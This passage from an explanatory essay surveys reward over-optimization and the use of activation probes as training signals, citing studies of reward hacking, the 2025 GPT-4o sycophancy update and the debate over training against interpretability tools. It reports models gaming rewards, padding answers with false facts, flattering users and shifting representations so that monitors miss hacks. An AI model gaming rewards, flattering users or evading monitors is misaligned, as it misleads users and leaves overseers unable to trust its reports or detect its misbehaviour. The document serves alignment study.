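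Their judge was a model, so the curves don't measure any gap between the judgements people give and what they want. The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and similar methods.

### Rewarding a correlate

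The nuisance quality can be one that usually accompanies good work. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal model's proxy reward rose during training, but its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers became 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Their score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to the maximum. These features increased together, so the figures don't show which of them the reward favoured.

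Length is the best-known correlate. Informative answers are often long, so a reward model can learn to favour length itself. Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. But correcting for a known correlate may not be enough. When the 2024 study of direct alignment methods added a length correction to the training objective, over-optimization remained and may have become worse.

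Pleasantness is the most likely correlate of an approval direction, since the two overlap so much in the data. A system trained on such a direction might describe the bypass in warmer and warmer terms without improving the plan. Subtracting a pleasantness score from the reward would help only with that correlate.

### Text unlike the training examples

A score can also be accurate for nearly everything a model currently writes but badly wrong about a few rare outputs. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this with a model that has only five possible outputs, so the results can be calculated exactly. One of its proxy scores overrates two poor outputs that are rare at first. As optimization makes high-scoring outputs more common, average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, because the proxy is right about the outputs that were already common. It then falls to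 0.40 as the overrated outputs become common too. Repeatedly selecting the highest-scoring outputs instead raised true reward to 0.68 before it fell towards 0.10.

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) saw something similar with a real probe in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the developers wanted. They trained Qwen3-4B on three tasks whose rewards had loopholes. In one, the model was rewarded for writing short biographies that were detailed, accurate and well written, and it learned to pack in facts whether or not they were true. A probe trained on other data caught 68 percent of the bad cases in its own training set, but only about 30 percent of those that emerged as the model learned to exploit the reward. The probe read the activations of the model being trained, so changes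 in those activations may explain part of the drop.

Accuracy measured beforehand was generally a poor guide to how well a monitor prevented hacking. On a programming task, Wong and colleagues compared real monitors with simulated ones that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time and erred at random. The simulated monitors prevented hacking at least as well as real ones of equal or higher accuracy. A model can learn to exploit mistakes only if they follow a pattern, as the overrated outputs in the five-output model do.

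### Changes in the representation

Even if the text stays ordinary, training can change how a model represents a concept, so the old direction no longer detects it. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* tested for this in Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training. The model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 toxic comments. A linear probe picked the least and most toxic reply to each comment, and direct preference optimization trained the model to prefer the least toxic one. For comparison, the researchers also trained the model on pairs picked by a classifier that reads only the text.

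They then measured how well three kinds of probe could detect toxicity in the trained model: the probes used in training, held-out probes fitted before training but not used in it, and new probes fitted after training. The probe figures are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| What picked the pairs | Toxic replies | Training probes | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | none used | 0.866 | 0.770 |
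| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Before training, 23 percent of replies were toxic. Training on a probe reduced toxicity and left it easy to detect. Toxicity became hardest to detect after training that used no probe, so leaving probes out of training doesn't guarantee that they will still work.

In a second experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score to the loss as a penalty. The probe used in training did become less accurate, with an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 after the same fine-tuning without the penalty. A new probe reached 0.973, so the model still represented the information along a slightly different direction.

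These results come from one small model with one run per condition, and the toxicity rates are based on 100 prompts, so 11 and 14 percent differ by three replies. AUC measures only whether toxic replies score higher than harmless ones, so it would not detect a drop in all the scores together, which the researchers suspect training caused. A developer who kept the old alarm threshold could then miss many toxic replies even though the ranking was still good.

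Wong and colleagues got a less encouraging result on their programming task, where the reward included a penalty for replies that the probe flagged. Most runs still ended in reward hacking that the probe missed. To measure how much the representations had changed, they ran the same text through the trained and original models and compared the probe's scores. At first the scores hardly differed, so the probe was wrong about the new text. The representations shifted later, after hacking had become common.

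The two studies may have reached different results because they produced their training data differently. In the toxicity study, the original model wrote all the candidate replies and the probe scored them once. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps writing new replies and the probe keeps scoring them, so training has many more chances to find the probe's mistakes. The toxicity study suggests a different explanation, that learning to prefer one reply over another gives the model an incentive to keep the features that distinguish them.

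### Winning real approval

In the cases so far, the measured score has differed from people's actual approval. A system can also win real approval by flattering or misleading people, and even a direction with a cosine of 1 would not protect against that. Gao and colleagues mention an early example, in which a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it was grasping a ball.

The clearest case of optimizing for approval in a widely used product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on April 24 and 25, 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and several other changes together weakened the main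 reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI made the changes at the same time, so the case doesn't show how much the ratings alone contributed.

Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the model, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' verdict and later called this "the wrong call". It began to withdraw the update on April 28. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default personality couldn't suit them all.

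The users genuinely approved of the conversation, but they were judging it while they were having it. Someone who likes being told to quit their job may feel differently a month later. A direction trained to predict thumbs-up ratings could predict them very well and still give the flattering reply a higher score.

Wong and colleagues reproduced a simple version of this in a medical chat task. Patients' questions came with a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. The model received a reward of 1 for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient. It became more likely to agree with patients' mistakes, even though correct answers received twice the reward. Agreeing is easier than diagnosing, so a model that often gets the diagnosis wrong can get the smaller reward more reliably.

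Sycophancy can also combine with the failures described above. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes padding, sycophantic agreement and made-up reasoning as strategies that work together. A long, confident and agreeable answer may please a rater more than an answer with only one of those qualities.

This evidence concerns flattery and agreement. It doesn't show systems trying to change what people approve of. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for deliberate strategies of that kind, and warned that their curves might not hold for systems capable of such strategies.

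### Whether to train on internal signals

Some researchers think developers should never use a model's internal signals in training. Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two well-known statements of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", and in 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique". In their view, internal signals are valuable because they can expose bad reasoning behind good behaviour. Training against a detector removes some of the bad reasoning and makes some of it harder to detect. If the detector stops flagging bad reasoning, developers can't tell whether the reasoning is gone or hidden.

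Neel Nanda, who later worked on the November 2026 study with Wong, defends research on using model internals in training in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026). He argues that all training uses an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and sees no basic reason to allow a model's outputs as a stand-in but forbid its internals. Some goals may be easier to specify using internals, such as that a model should not behave well only because it knows someone is watching. He also doubts that current tools audit models well enough for losing those tools to matter much yet.

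A commenter replied that developers need a detector that training hasn't touched. If they train on behaviour, they can still check the internals, but if they train on the internals, they may have nothing left to check. The commenter also worried that companies would adopt any method that seemed to work unless someone had already proved that it hid misbehaviour. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many tools, and that training against a linear probe might leave the other tools intact.

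Nanda pointed out that reward models are basically probes on a final activation, and that developers have used them without serious damage to interpretability. But because a reward model is a separate network that reads the finished text, the comparison supports using a probe on a separate model more than on the model in training.

The way developers use the probe in training also matters. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (williawa, 2026) describes two ways to do this. In one, developers add the probe's score to the loss, and training adjusts the activations directly to improve it. A slight change in the activations may improve the score without changing the behaviour. In the other, developers use the score only as a reward for replies the model has already written. If the model writes 32 replies and an accurate probe flags 16 as bad, nearly all of the other 16 are good, so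 training should mostly reinforce good behaviour.

This argument works better for one round of training than for hundreds. Suppose that 5 of every 100 replies that pass the probe are undetected hacks, and that hacks receive more reward, so each round doubles their number relative to honest replies. The ratio of hacks to honest replies then grows from 5 to 95 at the start to 160 to 95 after five rounds, when 63 percent of the replies are hacks. Wong and colleagues used the probe only to add a penalty to the reward, and most of their runs still ended in hacking.

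Goodfire, the company behind *Features as Rewards*, argues for training on a model's internals because internal signals would let developers correct the model during training. It compares ordinary training, where developers train a model, test it, adjust the set-up and start again, to a control system without feedback.

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models, but not about every possible AI. In the brain-like design he studies, one part holds beliefs and another holds desires. A detector could read the beliefs and send a reward that trains only the desires, so the reward would not directly change what the detector reads. He concedes that the AI would still be rewarded for a plan that escaped the detector by chance, and would repeat it. Language models don't have separate parts for beliefs and desires, so this approach doesn't help with the methods in the previous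 section.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) takes a middle position, recommending training on some measures of good behaviour and keeping others only for evaluation. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.) It also describes John Wentworth's stricter view that training even on outputs is dangerous, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

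In the toxicity study, training only on text damaged the probes, so leaving a model's internals alone doesn't guarantee that they stay readable. In the work by Wong and colleagues, a penalty in the reward was enough to shift the representations, so a probe may stop working even if training doesn't adjust the activations directly. A developer has to measure what happened in each case.

### Limits on drift

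The most common remedy is to limit how far training can move a model from its original behaviour. In the constructed example, stopping at *r* = 10 achieves two thirds of the maximum value and avoids the decline. But the developer sees only the measured score and cannot tell from it where the value peaks.

Developers often subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given divergence, the judge's score was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this could depend on their training settings. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates that the effect of a proxy's errors grows exponentially as the developer relaxes the penalty, so small changes in the penalty can matter a great deal.

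Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer a way to set the limit. If a developer has *M* human comparisons and allows a KL divergence of up to *K*, the greatest achievable gain grows roughly as

gain ∝ √min(ln *M*, *K*)

Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, more drift brings no further gain and risks over-optimization, so more data justifies only slightly more optimization. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln *M*, from 6.9 to 13.8, which raises the achievable gain by about 41 percent. In tests with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the formula fitted much better than growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*.

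A limit on drift can't help if the score is wrong about text that the model already writes. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* includes a second proxy that overrates the most common output. Even a method that could adjust only one setting exploited this error, and true reward fell from 0.31 to 0.04 while the proxy score reached 0.87. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell from 50 to 33 percent between the 15th and 45th of 476 training steps, while measured drift stayed below 0.01. Only an extremely tight limit could have prevented this.

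### A frozen reader

The frozen copy of the original model in *Features as Rewards* fully protects the reward from changes in the trained model's representations, but it hardly protects against the other failures. It still gives high scores to text that is long, strange or flattering. As training continues, the trained model's text may also move further from anything the frozen copy handles well.

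The developer must also run every reply through a second network. Wong and colleagues put their probes on the model being trained because they consider this more realistic for large training runs, so their results are better evidence about the risks of live probes than about those of frozen ones.

### Held-out and refitted probes

A held-out probe can't prevent over-optimization but may reveal it. If the training probe's score improves while a held-out probe still detects the problem, the developer should suspect that the model has adapted to the training probe. The toxicity study suggests that such probes can be fairly independent, since ten probes, each trained on different examples, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25.

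Separate monitors can still share blind spots. Wong and colleagues trained models against one language model judge, and its accuracy on those models' replies fell by 43 percent. The accuracy of three other judges that played no part in the training fell by 30 to 34 percent. A held-out probe also loses its independence if developers keep choosing the model version it rates best, because this selection is a kind of optimization.

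In the toxicity study, the original probe lost accuracy, but a new probe fitted after training worked well. Refitting *during* training is more controversial. Nanda expects it to make training more effective, but fears that repeated refitting would eventually make the model's representations unreadable by any probe. When Wong and colleagues refitted a probe on hacks from earlier runs of the programming task, the new probe suppressed hacking in new runs. But the representations shifted about as much as with the original probe, so the new probe lost accuracy even though the model's behaviour looked good.

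*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) repeatedly updated a proxy reward model with new judgements from an expert model. Each update made the proxy agree with the expert again. But a proxy trained only on the expert's numerical scores diverged again within 200 steps every time, while one that also learned from the expert's written feedback took longer to diverge. Unlike a single number, written reasons may teach a proxy which features of a reply matter.

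Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit of updating the reward model. If a developer divides the same total distance *d* into *k* equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final score rises by β*d* ln *k*. Each doubling of the number of stages adds 0.69β*d*. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last, and it leaves out errors in people's judgements, which every new reward model would learn again.

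How developers use a probe's output can matter as much as how they fit the probe. When Wong and colleagues discarded flagged replies instead of penalizing them, the representations no longer shifted, although some hacking continued. Heavier penalties suppressed more hacking, but at the heaviest setting, 40 percent of runs collapsed into giving only wrong answers. Easier training problems also reduced hacking, since a model can more often earn the reward by solving them. Without a monitor, hacking appeared in every run on the hard programming problems and in 60 percent of runs on the easy ones.

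In the medical chat task, the team combined easier problems, a more sensitive probe and discarding replies. Agreement with patients' mistakes fell by 22.4 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, while task performance dropped by only 1.2 points. The same approach reduced hacking in the biography task by just 9 points, compared with 86 points when a stronger language model acted as judge with a more sensitive threshold. The probe had probably never learned to recognize many of the false claims, so discarding more replies couldn't fix the problem.

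### Fresh human judgement

Of these remedies, only new human judgements can show whether people still approve of what a system does. Raters should see text the system wrote after training, because the probe's errors may be in text that did not exist when its developers collected the first labels. Raters should not see the probe's scores for that text.

OpenAI asked people about the GPT-4o update, and they preferred it. Asking more users the same question would probably have given the same answer with more confidence. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and said it would let testers' concerns block a release even when the measurements look good.

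Raters also need time and information that the system doesn't control. If an AI planned the bypass, the developer could give residents the full noise survey, let them question an independent engineer, and ask them again a year after the road opens. This is slow and expensive, so it can cover only a small share of a system's decisions. Developers could reserve it for the plans that score highest, where over-optimization is most likely.
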